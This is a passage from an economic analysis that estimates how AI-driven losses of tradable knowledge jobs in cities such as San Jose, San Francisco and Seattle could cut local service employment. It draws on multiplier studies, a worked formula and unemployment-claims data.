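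Acemoglu and Restrepo found the largest effects in manufacturing, but employment also fell in construction, retail and personal services, which they interpret as the result of lower local demand. The six jobs include both those the robot replaced directly and those lost as a consequence. The multiplier is the number of other jobs lost for each job replaced directly, so it would be 0.5 if the robot replaced four workers, 1 if it replaced three, and 2 if it replaced two.

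For the country as a whole, the estimate falls to about 3.3 jobs lost per robot. Nearly half of the local loss is made up elsewhere, because cheaper goods benefit buyers everywhere and profits go to owners in other places. The national figure depends on a model of trade between regions, whereas the local figure comes more directly from the data.

The main doubt about the study is that trouble in the car industry could look like an effect of robots, because the industry's share of local jobs explains about two thirds of the differences in exposure between zones. But Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robots in car plants and robots elsewhere had similar effects. The more exposed zones also had no unusual trend in jobs or wages between 1970 and 1990. The data stop in 2007, so the financial crisis that followed can't explain the losses. Other investment, including computers and software, had no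 negative effect on local jobs.

The robot estimates may understate the local job losses from AI, because more of the spending on robots stays in town. About two thirds of the cost of an industrial robot pays local specialists to install, program and maintain it, so some of the money a car plant saves on wages goes to technicians who shop in the same town. Most AI fees would leave the city. On the other hand, engineers have more savings than assembly workers and better prospects of finding other well-paid work, so their local spending might fall less.

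### San Jose after the dot-com crash

In 2000 and 2001, the share prices of internet companies collapsed, and firms in and around San Jose laid off large numbers of engineers. This is the closest historical case in its workers and location, because the engineers were highly paid, their product was tradable, and San Jose tops most lists of cities by exposure to AI.

San Jose after 2000 is a poor test of the loss multiplier, however, because engineers lost their pay at the same time as the country went into recession and residents' shares lost much of their value. The fall in share values could have closed restaurants even without layoffs. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues estimate that people spend 3.2 cents less each year for every dollar of stock wealth they lose, so a household whose shares fell by $250,000 would spend $8,000 less a year. If half of that cut fell on local services, 15 such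 households would reduce local service spending by as much as the engineer in the earlier example who lost $120,000 in pay. Many people in San Jose held technology shares, so these cuts would add up quickly. Dividing the service jobs the city lost by the technology jobs it lost would attribute the effects of all three shocks to the engineers' lost pay.

Many internet companies also closed, so they stopped buying from caterers, cleaners and lawyers as well as paying staff. Companies that replace workers with AI would probably stay open, and their shares might rise. The dot-com crash is therefore probably close to the worst case for local service jobs, for a given number of engineering jobs lost.

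### Office workers who kept their pay but stayed at home

During the pandemic, many knowledge workers kept their salaries but stopped spending them near the office or at restaurants in their neighbourhood. *The Geography of Remote Work* (Althoff, Eckert and colleagues, 2021) used this change to study how much low-paid service workers depend on well-paid ones.

People could do 79 percent of jobs from home across four industries: information, finance and insurance, professional services, and the management of companies. These industries cluster in dense cities, which is why more than half of workers in the densest commuting zones worked remotely in May 2020, compared with just over a fifth in the least dense.

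Dense cities also had earlier outbreaks and stricter lockdowns, so comparing New York with a small town would not separate the effect of losing office workers' spending from the effect of restaurants being closed by law. Althoff and colleagues instead compared neighbourhoods within the same city in the same month, where the rules and the spread of the disease were similar. In neighbourhoods where a larger share of residents had worked in the four industries before the pandemic, visits to local service businesses, residents' spending on services and rents all fell more, and more residents left.

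Low-skilled service workers in big cities lost more hours per worker than those in rural areas. This comparison is weaker than the one within cities because it includes the effect of stricter lockdowns. The comparison within cities is also imperfect, because office workers could stay at home and may have been more cautious about infection than their neighbours, and an AI layoff would not cause such caution. The study also gives no multiplier, because it has no count of lost tradable jobs to compare with the lost spending.

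The pandemic separates the effect of local spending from the effect of pay. In the earlier arithmetic, a city loses 0.38 service jobs when an engineer keeps a full salary but halves spending on local services, the same as when an engineer takes a local job at half the old pay. A city can therefore lose service jobs even if its payroll hasn't fallen. AI layoffs would instead reduce spending by lowering pay. But if AI firms keep a smaller staff in San Jose and let the rest work from cheaper places, the pandemic becomes a closer precedent.

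### Are losses larger than gains?

Only a few of these cases give a number that can be set beside the growth estimates.

| Loss | Other jobs lost per job | Measured after |
|---|---|---|
| Appalachian coal, 1983–1989 (Black and colleagues) | 0.35 | One year |
| Appalachian coal, 1983–1989 (Black and colleagues) | 1.10 | Five years |
| Appalachian coal, 2011–2021 (Nason and colleagues) | 0.6, or about 1.8 per coal job actually lost | Five years |
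| Appalachian coal, 2011–2021 (Nason and colleagues) | 1.0 | Ten years |
| West German layoffs, 1981–2004 (Gathmann and colleagues) | 0.40 | Four years |

The loss multiplier is probably at least as large as the gain multiplier, and may be about 50% larger. The best evidence is the coal study, the only one that measures both gains and losses in the same places. Over five years, it found a multiplier of 1.10 for losses and 0.72 for gains. However, its sample is small, and people during the bust were better educated and more willing to move than people during the boom. The German figure of 0.40 is close to the 0.48 that Moretti and Thulin found for Sweden by pooling gains and losses, which suggests the two multipliers are roughly equal, but these studies cover different countries and use different methods.

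When a city loses export jobs and becomes cheaper, other exporters should hire more, which would offset some of the losses. But in the coal counties, factories added no jobs even though local pay fell, and in Germany, pay did not fall and other exporters cut jobs. Vom Berge and Schmillen's results suggest that the offset can work when layoffs are small, but layoffs would not be small in a software city facing widespread displacement.

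Coal counties and German factory districts are also imperfect guides to San Jose. Engineers' higher pay should raise the multiplier, but suppliers lose less business when the employer stays open, and it is unclear which difference matters more. For software and finance jobs, it is reasonable to start from the earlier range of 0.6 to 2 service jobs per tradable job and use 1.5 times that range, or 0.9 to 3, as the high case for a city in decline.

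## A worked estimate for one city

A rough forecast of the service jobs a city would lose needs only four numbers:

service jobs lost = D × (1 − r) × (1 − k) × m

- D is the number of tradable knowledge jobs in the city that AI displaces.
- r is the share of those jobs that other tradable jobs in the city replace.
- k is the share of the usual spending loss that the city avoids because some of the money employers save stays in town.
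- m is the local multiplier.

A hypothetical city has 1,000,000 jobs, of which 125,000 are tradable knowledge jobs. AI displaces 16 percent of these, or 20,000 (D). Medical device makers, AI companies and other exporters add 8,000 jobs (r = 0.4), which leaves a net loss of 12,000. The remaining staff and local shareholders spend part of the saved pay in the city, which replaces a fifth of the lost spending (k = 0.2). The effect on local services is then the same as losing 9,600 jobs and all their pay.

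The city loses 4,800 service jobs with a multiplier of 0.5, 9,600 with a multiplier of 1, 19,200 with a multiplier of 2, and about 47,000 with Moretti's multiplier of 4.9 for high-tech jobs.

The value of r is optimistic. Other exporters added almost no jobs in the Appalachian coal counties, and in the German districts they cut about 0.8 jobs for each job lost in the original layoff, which makes r negative. Replacement jobs also count fully only if they pay as much as the old ones. If the 8,000 new jobs paid half as much, they would support about as much local spending as 4,000 of the old ones. That would lower r to 0.2 and raise the loss at a multiplier of 1 from 9,600 to 12,800.

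The right r also depends on the multiplier. Bartik and Sotherland's multiplier already includes jobs at exporters that hire because the city has become cheaper, so the r used with it should count only tradable jobs that would have arrived anyway, for example at growing AI companies. Moretti's multiplier applies to the net change in tradable jobs, so its r should count both kinds of jobs.

### Which input matters most

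The table changes one input at a time and holds the others at D = 20,000, r = 0.4, k = 0.2 and m = 1.

| Input | Range | Service jobs lost | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 5,800 to 42,000 | 2,800 to 20,100 | 7.2 |
| m | 0.6 to 3 | 5,800 to 28,800 | 5.0 |
| r | 0.6 to 0 | 6,400 to 16,000 | 2.5 |
| k | 0.28 to 0.05 | 8,600 to 11,400 | 1.3 |

The range for D has the same proportions as Digital Planet's slowest, middle and fastest national scenarios. The range for m runs from the British digital economy figure to the high case for a city in decline. The values of k come from the earlier example of an engineer's saved pay, with and without a share for the remaining staff. The upper value of r is a guess.

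The number of displaced jobs is therefore the most important unknown, followed by the multiplier. This ranking depends on rejecting the largest published multipliers, because accepting all values from 0.5 to 4.9 would give the multiplier a tenfold range, wider than the range for displaced jobs. If all four inputs take their lowest or highest values together, the loss ranges from about 1,000 to about 120,000 service jobs, though such combinations are unlikely.

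Although k matters least in most cities, it could decide the result in San Francisco. Under the earlier assumptions about AI fees, the fees from about 200,000 automated jobs elsewhere would bring enough money into the city to cancel the service job losses from 20,000 displaced local engineers.

### San Jose and Riverside

Riverside-San Bernardino, an area of warehouses and suburbs east of Los Angeles, is one of the large metropolitan areas that Digital Planet expects AI to affect least. It is a useful comparison with San Jose because California publishes the same detailed job counts for both. The San Jose figures below are for April 2026 and come from the California Employment Development Department's *San Jose-Sunnyvale-Santa Clara Metropolitan Statistical Area (MSA)* (2026). The Riverside figures are for November 2025 and come from the department's *Riverside-San Bernardino-Ontario Metropolitan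 Statistical Area (MSA)* (2026). The loss rates are the national ones in Digital Planet's middle scenario. Totals may not add up because of rounding.

| Industry | Projected loss | San Jose jobs | San Jose jobs lost | Riverside jobs | Riverside jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 18.3% | 96,200 | 17,600 | 12,600 | 2,300 |
| Finance and insurance | 16.5% | 20,600 | 3,400 | 21,100 | 3,500 |
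| Professional, scientific and technical services | 15.6% | 158,700 | 24,800 | 48,300 | 7,500 |
| Management of companies | 14.1% | 58,600 | 8,300 | 8,800 | 1,200 |
| **Total** | | **334,100** | **54,000** | **90,800** | **14,600** |

These four industries provide 29 percent of the jobs in San Jose and 5 percent in Riverside. Some of those jobs serve local customers, so using the totals would overstate D. A simple correction is to count only the jobs each industry has beyond its national share of employment. For example, Digital Planet's figures imply that the information industry employs about 1.9 percent of American workers, which would be 22,000 people in an area the size of San Jose. The other 74,000 information jobs there presumably serve customers elsewhere. The same calculation gives 74,000 tradable jobs in professional services, 37,000 in management and none in finance, where San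 Jose's share of jobs is below the national average. Applying the loss rates to these jobs gives a D of about 30,000.

That estimate is probably too low, because the national loss rates don't suit San Jose. The information industry includes film studios, newspapers and telephone companies, which employ fewer programmers than software firms do. San Jose also has 76,300 jobs in computer and electronics manufacturing. Digital Planet projects a loss of only 4.3 percent for manufacturing, but Bartik and Sotherland calculated that a third of workers in computer and electronics manufacturing nationwide are in scientific, engineering or technical occupations.

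Comparing two projections for San Jose gives an estimate of the error. Applying the national rates to every industry gives a loss of about 92,000 jobs, or 7.9 percent. The Fletcher School's *Fletcher's Digital Planet launches American AI Jobs Risk Index* reports that Digital Planet's own projection, which starts from occupations, puts 9.9 percent of the area's jobs at risk. That would be about 116,000 jobs. If the roughly 23,000 jobs missing from the first estimate all belong to engineers and other tradable workers, D rises to about 54,000, the same as if every job in the four industries were tradable.

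In Riverside, all four industries are smaller than the national average, so the correction gives a D of zero. This is too low, since some firms there must have clients in Los Angeles or further away, but 14,600 is an upper limit.

Using r = 0.4 and k = 0.2 again, the losses of service jobs are:

| | m = 0.6 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Jose, D = 30,000 | 8,600 | 14,400 | 28,800 | 43,200 |
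| San Jose, D = 54,000 | 15,600 | 25,900 | 51,800 | 77,800 |
| Riverside, D = 14,600 (ceiling) | 4,200 | 7,000 | 14,000 | 21,000 |

At a multiplier of 1, San Jose would lose between 1.2 and 2.2 percent of its jobs in this way, and Riverside at most 0.4 percent. The two areas probably have different multipliers, though. Bartik and Sotherland found that high-tech jobs each supported close to two other jobs in established clusters, but few or none in places with little high-tech industry. The columns on the right are therefore more relevant to San Jose, and those on the left to Riverside.

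More recent figures for broad industry groups make little difference. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *San Jose-Sunnyvale-Santa Clara, CA Economy at a Glance* lists 96,900 information jobs in October 2026, slightly more than in April. The bureau's *Riverside-San Bernardino-Ontario, CA Economy at a Glance* lists 10,900 information jobs in September. Both that count and the one for professional and business services are lower than before, which would reduce Riverside's ceiling to about 13,500.

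### Why the multiplier does not apply to every exposed job

Applying Digital Planet's rates to every industry gives about 87,000 lost jobs in Riverside and 92,000 in San Jose. With r = 0.4, k = 0.2 and a multiplier of 1, the formula would then predict 42,000 further service job losses in Riverside and 44,000 in San Jose. The two areas would look almost equally vulnerable, but Riverside's estimate would be at least six times too high.

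Applying the multiplier to all 87,000 jobs is a mistake, because many of them don't bring money into the area. About 13,000 are in public schools and colleges, 11,000 are in health care and social assistance, and 7,000 are in shops. Most of these workers serve residents, so their jobs are among the local service jobs the multiplier is supposed to predict. Multiplying them counts some jobs twice, once as a cause of local job losses and once as a result. A shop assistant who loses a job does spend less at the café next door, but the later rounds of spending in the multiplier already include such cuts.

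### If AI also automates local services

The formula leaves out waiters, nurses and shop assistants whose own work AI takes over. Those losses need a separate line in the estimate, and they could easily exceed the losses from reduced spending. If two thirds of the jobs in the million-job city are local, automating 1.5 percent of them removes 10,000 jobs, slightly more than the 9,600 lost through reduced spending at a multiplier of 1.

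In San Jose, Digital Planet's rates imply about 6,200 jobs lost directly to automation in health care and social assistance, 2,700 in retail, 1,600 in construction and 500 in hotels and food service. These total 11,000, compared with 14,400 from lost spending in the lower case. Adding the two overstates the total a little, because some jobs are counted in both.

Automation in local services also makes the multiplier smaller. If AI let restaurants and salons serve the same customers with a fifth fewer workers, each job would need $125,000 of revenue instead of the $100,000 assumed earlier, and the multiplier would fall from 0.75 to 0.57. Each engineer's lost spending would then destroy fewer jobs because services would already employ fewer people. Neither calculation includes the jobs that might be saved if cheaper services attracted more customers.

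### How quickly the losses arrive

The formula gives a final total but no date for reaching it, and Digital Planet's loss rates have no firm dates either, so even the start date of the process is uncertain.

Bartik and Sotherland's estimate for high-tech industries is the best guide to the delay between the first losses and the rest. Each high-tech job gained led to 0.40 other jobs in the same year, 0.93 after two years and 0.97 after five. The figures for other industries were 0.27, 0.76 and 0.16.

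Suppose high-tech job losses follow the same path in reverse. In the million-job city, with k at 0.2 and r at zero, displacing all 20,000 workers at once would remove about 6,400 other jobs in the first year and 15,500 eventually. If employers instead cut 4,000 jobs a year for five years, the city would lose about 1,300 other jobs in the first year. Assuming the multiplier rises steadily between the published points, the loss would reach roughly 12,500 by the fifth year, and another 3,000 jobs would disappear after the last layoffs. An official who looked at restaurants and shops in the first year would therefore see less than a tenth of the eventual losses.

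The estimate is also relative to what would otherwise have happened, so total employment might never fall. San Jose added about 23,000 jobs in the year to October 2026. If that pace continued, a loss of 14,400 service jobs spread over five years would reduce job growth by about an eighth, and could easily go unnoticed.

### Jobs in the city, not residents out of work

The rise in unemployment among San Jose residents could differ from the estimated 14,400 lost service jobs. The California Employment Development Department counts jobs where people work and unemployment where they live. Its job count leaves out the self-employed and counts someone with two part-time restaurant jobs twice. Restaurants can also cut hours without cutting jobs. Unemployment would also depend on how many of the people who lose these jobs find other work or move away.

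Commuting widens the gap. In October 2026, San Jose had 1,192,700 jobs but only 1,031,400 employed residents, so many of its workers live elsewhere and would be unemployed there if laid off. Riverside had the opposite imbalance in September, with 1,714,900 jobs and 2,096,200 employed residents. Its survey of residents includes people who commute to the coast, while its survey of employers does not (Claremont McKenna College, 2026).

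Riverside's estimate is too low in one respect. When a Riverside resident loses an office job on the coast, the formula assigns the lost job, and all the spending it supported, to the coastal city. But commuters buy lunch near the office and do much of their other spending near home, on things like haircuts, dentist visits and house repairs. Some of Riverside's service jobs therefore depend on knowledge work that its own employment figures don't include. A better estimate for a commuter area would count displaced workers by where they live, or treat the coast and the inland suburbs as one labour market.

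## What the data from exposed cities show so far

San Francisco lost about 17,900 tech jobs between 2023 and 2025, and unemployment claims from workers highly exposed to AI have risen across the Bay Area since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It is much less clear that AI caused these losses, or that many waiters and shop assistants have lost their jobs as a result.

### Unemployment claims in California

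California has some of the most detailed data on layoffs of exposed workers, because people who claim unemployment benefit there choose their old occupation from a list. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) matches these occupations with two measures of AI exposure, Eloundou's ratings of what language models could speed up and Anthropic's records of what people use Claude for. The researchers, from the California Policy Lab at the University of California, built a monthly tracker with the state's employment department. They call an occupation highly exposed if its score is in the top quarter, which includes both software developers and customer service representatives.

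Up to May 2026, statewide claims from highly exposed occupations rose and fell roughly in line with claims from other occupations. Highly exposed occupations accounted for 30.3 percent of all claims in 2023–2025, up from 27.8 percent in 2017–2019, but the increase was not statistically significant.

In the Bay Area, claims from highly exposed workers rose by more than 50 percent after ChatGPT's release and stayed high compared with the rest of the state. Across California, monthly claims from workers with a bachelor's degree and a highly exposed job rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023. They had fallen to about 16,000 by May 2026, reversing about two thirds of the increase.

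Hyman and colleagues do not attribute the Bay Area increase to AI, and the timing supports their caution. The average exposure of people claiming benefit there started to rise several months before ChatGPT existed and peaked in mid-2023, when few firms had had time to reorganise their work around it. The researchers think the early rise probably reflects the end of the pandemic hiring boom. They find the continued high claims in 2025 and 2026 harder to explain without AI. The California Employment Development Department's *AI and the Labor Market* likewise describes the tracker as a descriptive signal, not causal evidence.

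*California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent decline in statewide unemployment claims from workers highly exposed to AI. The three-month average fell by 4.4 percent in September 2026, to about 49,900, using Eloundou's exposure ratings, and by 9.1 percent, to about 65,300, using the Claude measure.

To check whether the tracker could detect AI layoffs, the researchers looked at six large employers that had announced "AI-driven" mass layoffs in 2024 and 2025. Their staff filed about 100 claims a week before the layoffs. Claims jumped in the week of the layoffs, mostly among highly exposed workers, and about 58 percent of the affected employees claimed benefits within ten weeks. This shows that the tracker detects mass layoffs of office workers, but it is weaker evidence that AI took over the work. The researchers chose the six employers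 largely from company statements and press coverage, and a company may prefer to credit AI for cuts it would have made anyway.

Unemployment claims also miss people who find a new job quickly, the self-employed, and young workers who haven't earned enough to qualify. They don't count jobs that employers stop filling, either. If a firm with 10,000 engineers loses a tenth of them each year and replaces nobody, it has about 7,300 after three years without any layoffs.

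Unemployment benefits replace little of the business that restaurants and shops lose. California pays at most $450 a week for up to 26 weeks. The engineer in the earlier example took home $120,000 a year, or about $2,300 a week, so the benefit would replace about a fifth of that pay.

### How much displacement the null results can rule out

Hyman and colleagues cite two studies that also found no overall effect. The Budget Lab at Yale saw no significant trend in the AI exposure of unemployed Americans, and Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish firms that adopted AI did not significantly change their employment patterns. Other studies cited by Hyman and colleagues found that employers had fewer entry-level workers in exposed office jobs after ChatGPT's release. Both results can be true, since entry-level office workers are a small part of the workforce and slower hiring may not raise unemployment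 right away.

A finding of no significant effect can still be consistent with many job losses, as a rough calculation from the California figures shows. If 49,900 highly exposed claims are 30.3 percent of the total, Californians file about 165,000 claims a month. The 2.5-point rise in the highly exposed share is then about 4,100 claims a month. If 58 percent of displaced workers claim benefits, as in the six mass layoffs, that is about 7,100 lost jobs a month, or 85,000 a year. Hyman and colleagues could not distinguish an increase of this size from chance.

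The worked example's higher estimate for San Jose was 54,000 displaced tradable jobs. All of them could disappear within a year without clearly changing the statewide share, because the state has nearly 40 million people. Regional figures therefore matter more for local service workers than state or national ones, where a severe shock to one city may not be visible.

The null results rule out some of the faster scenarios. If Digital Planet's middle projection had already begun, with losses spread evenly over five years and California's share proportional to its population, about 214,000 Californians would lose their jobs each year. That would add about 10,000 claims a month, mostly from highly exposed workers, and raise that group's claims by about a fifth. Hyman and colleagues would very probably have noticed the increase. But employers could cut the same number of jobs through a mix of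 layoffs and unfilled vacancies, and the tracker would then show only part of the loss.

Monthly job counts, which include the effects of slower hiring, so far show no collapse in knowledge work in California. The state added 1,900 jobs in information and 11,600 in professional and business services in October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *California Added 148,700 Jobs in 2026* (2026), which summarises a release from the governor's office. Unemployment fell from 5.4 percent in January to 5.0 percent in October. San Jose has also been adding jobs overall.

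### San Francisco's boom without the jobs

*AI's Role in San Francisco's Economic Recovery* (Egan, 2026) compares the current AI boom with the city's two earlier tech booms. Egan, the city's chief economist, counts software publishing, online services, computer services and scientific research as tech. The last two rows of the table are calculated from Egan's figures.

| | 1997–2000 | 2011–2013 | 2023–2025 |
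|---|---|---|---|
| Bay Area venture capital, 2025 dollars | About $130 billion | About $65 billion | $405.5 billion |
| Change in the city's tech jobs | +17,175 | +19,800 | −17,900 |
| Change in all the city's jobs | +42,300 | +87,100 | −46,900 |
| Change in jobs outside tech | +25,125 | +67,300 | −29,000 |
| Other jobs gained or lost per tech job | 1.5 | 3.4 | 1.6 |

The 1.6 in the last column is well within the range of published multipliers, but it isn't a multiplier because it counts all job changes in the rest of the city's economy, whether or not tech caused them. The 2011–2013 figure is twice as high partly because the whole country was recovering from a recession. Jobs outside tech also include bankers and consultants, whose employers had their own reasons to leave or shrink.

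A more careful guess uses Bartik and Sotherland's year-by-year estimates, in which each high-tech job eventually supports about one other job. If losses follow the same path as gains and San Francisco lost its 17,900 tech jobs evenly over three years, about 12,000 other jobs would have disappeared by the end of 2025. That is around 40 percent of the 29,000 the city actually lost. If each tech job eventually supported two others, as they found in established tech clusters, the loss would be about 24,000, or 80 percent. Lost tech pay could therefore explain less than half of the decline or most of it, and the city's totals aren't enough to tell which.

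Egan gives two main reasons why so much AI money has produced so few jobs. First, the rest of the city's tech sector shrank at the same time, which Egan thinks is likely due in part to AI. Second, AI companies employ fewer people and spend more on equipment than earlier tech firms did. The second reason suggests that the earlier guess, that 30 percent of AI fees become pay for local staff, is much too high. If so, the city would need fees from many more than ten automated jobs to make up for each local engineer.

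San Francisco began to recover in 2026. In October 2025, the San Francisco Controller's Office's *Status of the San Francisco Economy* (2025) still described falling tech employment, though the declines were smaller than in 2023 or 2024. By May 2026, the office saw year-on-year growth in information jobs and signs that tech hiring may have bottomed out. The second-quarter edition of *Status of the San Francisco Economy* (2026) put the city's unemployment rate at 3.7 percent. Tech employment was growing only modestly, and most of the new jobs over the previous year were in health care and tourism.

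Service jobs therefore grew while tech had barely begun to recover. This is weak evidence against a link between the two, because health care and tourism depend less on local engineers than other services do. Hotels sell mainly to visitors, and by March 2026 their monthly revenue had passed its pre-pandemic level for the first time. Insurers and the government pay for much of health care. When software engineers lose their salaries, restaurants, hair salons and home repair businesses should lose sales first, but the official statistics group these businesses with hotels and hospitals in broad categories.

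The monthly figures don't show whether AI is reducing local service jobs either. *All Employees*, a series on FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service, shows leisure and hospitality jobs in the San Francisco-Oakland area falling from 263,700 in June 2026 to 261,200 in October. The series is not seasonally adjusted, so this 1 percent drop could simply reflect fewer tourists in autumn.

New wealth may also be holding up local spending. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues estimate that each extra dollar of share wealth raises spending by 3.2 cents a year. At that rate, $10 billion of new share wealth held by residents would raise spending by $320 million a year. If half went to local services, and each service job needed $100,000 of revenue as before, this would support about 2,000 jobs, including those created by later rounds of spending. If the city lost 0.75 service jobs for each lost tech job, or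 about 13,400 in all, about $67 billion of new share wealth would offset the loss. Staff at private AI companies may spend less than this estimate implies because they can't easily sell their shares.

Egan finds that the AI boom has so far affected housing more than anything else. Asking rents for vacant apartments in San Francisco rose 14 percent between March and July 2026, and house prices there were rising at double-digit annual rates while prices statewide fell. There has been no sustained rise in building permits, so more of the new money goes into rents and less into new jobs, as Moretti's framework predicts. A waiter who has to move would pay $350 a month more for an apartment that rented for $2,500 in March, and a restaurant may have to raise wages to keep staff.

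### Seattle

Seattle also depends heavily on tech but has received much less AI investment than San Francisco. Comparing the two gives some idea of how tech layoffs affect a city without a local AI boom to offset them.

| | San Francisco | Seattle |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, June 2026 | 3.7% (city) | 5.2% (metropolitan area) |
| Tech jobs | Down 17,900 in 2023–2025, growing modestly in 2026 | Information sector is the largest source of layoff notices |
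| All jobs | Growing faster in 2026 | Down about 3,200 in the year to early 2026 |
| Service jobs | Gains in health care and tourism | More layoff notices in hotels, restaurants and shops in 2025 |
| Housing | Rents up 14% in four months | Stalled |

Axios (2026) reported that Seattle's unemployment rate passed Washington state's in November 2025 and reached 5.2 percent in January, compared with 5.0 percent for the state. Paul Turek, an economist at the state's employment department, told Axios that Seattle's rate had previously exceeded the state's only during major disruptions such as the Great Recession and the pandemic. By June, the Washington State Employment Security Department put both rates at 5.2 percent, compared with 4.2 percent nationally.

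Of the evidence from the two cities, the layoff notices come closest to the pattern that lost spending would produce. Larger employers have to give public notice of mass layoffs. In Seattle and the surrounding King County, the information sector has filed the most notices in every year on record, but notices from accommodation and food services and from retail rose notably in 2025, according to the Workforce Development Council of Seattle-King County's *Workforce Index* (2026). If engineers' lost pay were hurting local services, notices from restaurants and shops would follow those from tech firms, as they seem to have done. But a chain closing shops nationwide would also add to the count, and the small restaurants most likely to fail when engineers stop eating out usually don't have to file.

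Other figures suggest that Seattle's problems go beyond tech. Employment fell in eight of Washington's ten largest counties between March 2025 and March 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *County Employment and Wages in Washington* (2026). The largest falls, of 0.7 percent, were in Whatcom County on the Canadian border and Yakima County, a farming area, neither of which is a software centre. Statewide, retail lost 4,100 jobs over the year that Axios covered, but leisure and hospitality added 3,400. News From The States (2026) reported that leisure and hospitality also provided 4,800 of the 10,600 jobs that Washington added in May. Some of the new jobs may have been in Seattle, but the statewide figures don't separate them.

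Unemployment in King County, which includes Seattle, was 4.8 percent in September 2026, according to the Washington State Employment Security Department's *King County profile*. The statewide rate was 4.3 percent, according to the department's *Labor market county profiles*. In January, the county's rate was slightly lower than the state's. Harvest work lowers unemployment in rural counties in early autumn, so part of the change is probably seasonal.

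Housing markets in San Francisco and Seattle show the same divide. Schlosser (2026), in *AI wealth fuels San Francisco's housing boom*, describes a report in which the property company Redfin attributes San Francisco's recovery partly to OpenAI and Anthropic and finds that job cuts at tech firms are hurting Seattle.

### Microsoft's buyout offer

In October 2026, Microsoft, based in Redmond, near Seattle, offered voluntary buyouts to 60,000 people, or about 27 percent of its roughly 223,000 employees, according to ABC News' *Microsoft offers quarter of global workforce voluntary buyouts* (2026), an Associated Press story. These employees work in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and India, and they can decline the offer, so the total doesn't measure job losses in the Seattle area. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft makes new ‘voluntary exit’ offer*, reports that the company expects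 a much smaller share to accept than took its retirement programme in the spring.

Confirmed cuts are far smaller. In July Microsoft said it was eliminating 4,800 jobs, about 2.1 percent of its workforce, many of them in its Xbox games business. Neither story shows that AI took over the work of the people leaving. Microsoft's shares reached a record high the month of the buyout offer. The company is spending heavily on AI, so it may be cutting payroll partly to pay for chips and buildings.

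That would not count as displacement, but it would affect a restaurant in Redmond the same way. The area loses the pay in both cases, and the money goes to chip makers and to data centres that are mostly elsewhere.

### Other explanations for the tech losses

Four other changes hit tech cities in the same years, and each would produce some of the same data.

Tech firms hired quickly during the pandemic in 2020 and 2021, when people spent more time online, and later found that they had too many staff. This overhiring explains the timing of the peak in California claims better than AI does. That explanation becomes less convincing with each year that claims stay high, since firms should have finished correcting for overhiring by 2026.

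The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 5 percent by mid-2023. High rates hurt young tech companies in particular, because investors value them for profits many years away. The increases began eight months before ChatGPT's release, which fits the early rise in AI exposure among Bay Area unemployment claimants.

San Francisco's office attendance has recovered less since the pandemic than that of most large American cities. Its office vacancy rate went from the lowest in the country to the highest, and although it has since fallen, it still exceeds 30 percent. As in the pandemic, remote work takes customers away from downtown restaurants even if no tech worker loses a job.

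**Relocation.** Egan found that tech companies founded before the pandemic have kept reducing the share of their payroll that is in San Francisco. Some of these jobs went to other states, and some may have stayed in the Bay Area. The Miami Herald reported that in May 2026, San Francisco and neighbouring San Mateo County lost 500 tech jobs while the South Bay, around San Jose, gained 1,200 and the East Bay gained 500. Engineers who now work in San Jose instead of San Francisco buy their lunches there, but many still live in the same place and use the same dentist.

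Looking outside tech can help separate AI from these causes. If AI were displacing exposed workers across industries, both programmers in San Francisco and insurance clerks in Sacramento should be losing jobs. Hyman and colleagues found that the share of claims from highly exposed occupations stayed fairly stable in most industries between 2022 and 2025. Finance and insurance had the highest share throughout. This suggests that something specific to tech explains most of the increase. But tech firms also adopted AI earlier than most others, so AI displacement that started in tech would produce much the same pattern.

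If most of the losses come from pandemic hiring and interest rates, they should stop on their own, and the service jobs could come back when the engineers do. If AI is the main cause, the losses will probably grow as the technology improves.

### Comparisons across many places

Studies of hundreds of places can rule out local accidents better than two case studies can, but few cover the years since 2022. Bonfiglioli and colleagues' study of American commuting zones, which stops in 2020, found that the job losses fell mainly on low-skill workers. A fall in high-wage pay is an unlikely cause of these losses, because the best-paid tenth of workers gained jobs in the same places. AI may have replaced service workers directly, or middle-income residents may have had less to spend. The Beijing study covers the period after ChatGPT's release, but it measured wages, not service jobs.

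The California tracker could support a closer test, because its data are public and cover every region. If lost spending is reducing service employment, unemployment claims from cooks, shop assistants and other workers with little AI exposure should rise in the Bay Area a year or two after claims from programmers do, and by more than in the rest of the state. However, the state assigns people to the region where they live, so a laid-off cook who commuted to San Francisco from the Central Valley would count as a Central Valley job loss. Workers without legal status can't claim unemployment benefits, so the data probably also miss many job losses in restaurant kitchens and cleaning firms.

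### What the losses so far imply for 2027

Service jobs disappear some time after tech jobs do, so tech cuts from recent years will still be affecting some cities in 2027. Under the same assumptions as before, San Francisco's tech losses of 2023–2025 would have removed about 12,000 other jobs by the end of 2025 and about 17,000 by the end of 2027. The additional 5,000 losses would be hard to notice because the city may well add jobs overall in those two years, and new tech hiring could offset them.

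In Seattle, the largest known source of further losses is Microsoft. If a tenth of the 60,000 people accept the buyout and half of those who accept work in the Seattle area, the area would lose 3,000 well-paid jobs. At the earlier range of 0.6 to 2 service jobs per tradable job, it would eventually lose another 1,800 to 6,000 service jobs, but only about 1,200 of them in the first year if the delay matches the one Bartik and Sotherland measured. Severance pay would delay some of the loss until 2028. King County has 1,476,100 jobs, and the total fell by 4,300 between August and September 2026. Even if the formula is exactly right, the first year's service job losses would be smaller than an ordinary monthly change in that total.

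## Who moves away and who stays

A displaced engineer who leaves San Jose takes a whole household's spending away from the city's restaurants and salons, but also stops competing for the jobs that remain, so the effect on local service workers depends on how many people leave and which ones.

### The classic account

Unemployment in Massachusetts rose from 3.2 percent in 1987, well below the national rate, to 9.0 percent in 1991, more than two points above it. The slump prompted Blanchard and Katz's *Regional Evolutions* (1992), which examines how American states had recovered from job losses over the previous 40 years.

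When a state lost 1 percent of its jobs relative to the rest of the country, its unemployment rate rose by about a third of a percentage point in the first year. The state lost more jobs over the next few years, leaving employment permanently about 1.3 percent lower. But unemployment returned to normal within five to seven years, mainly because people moved out of the state.

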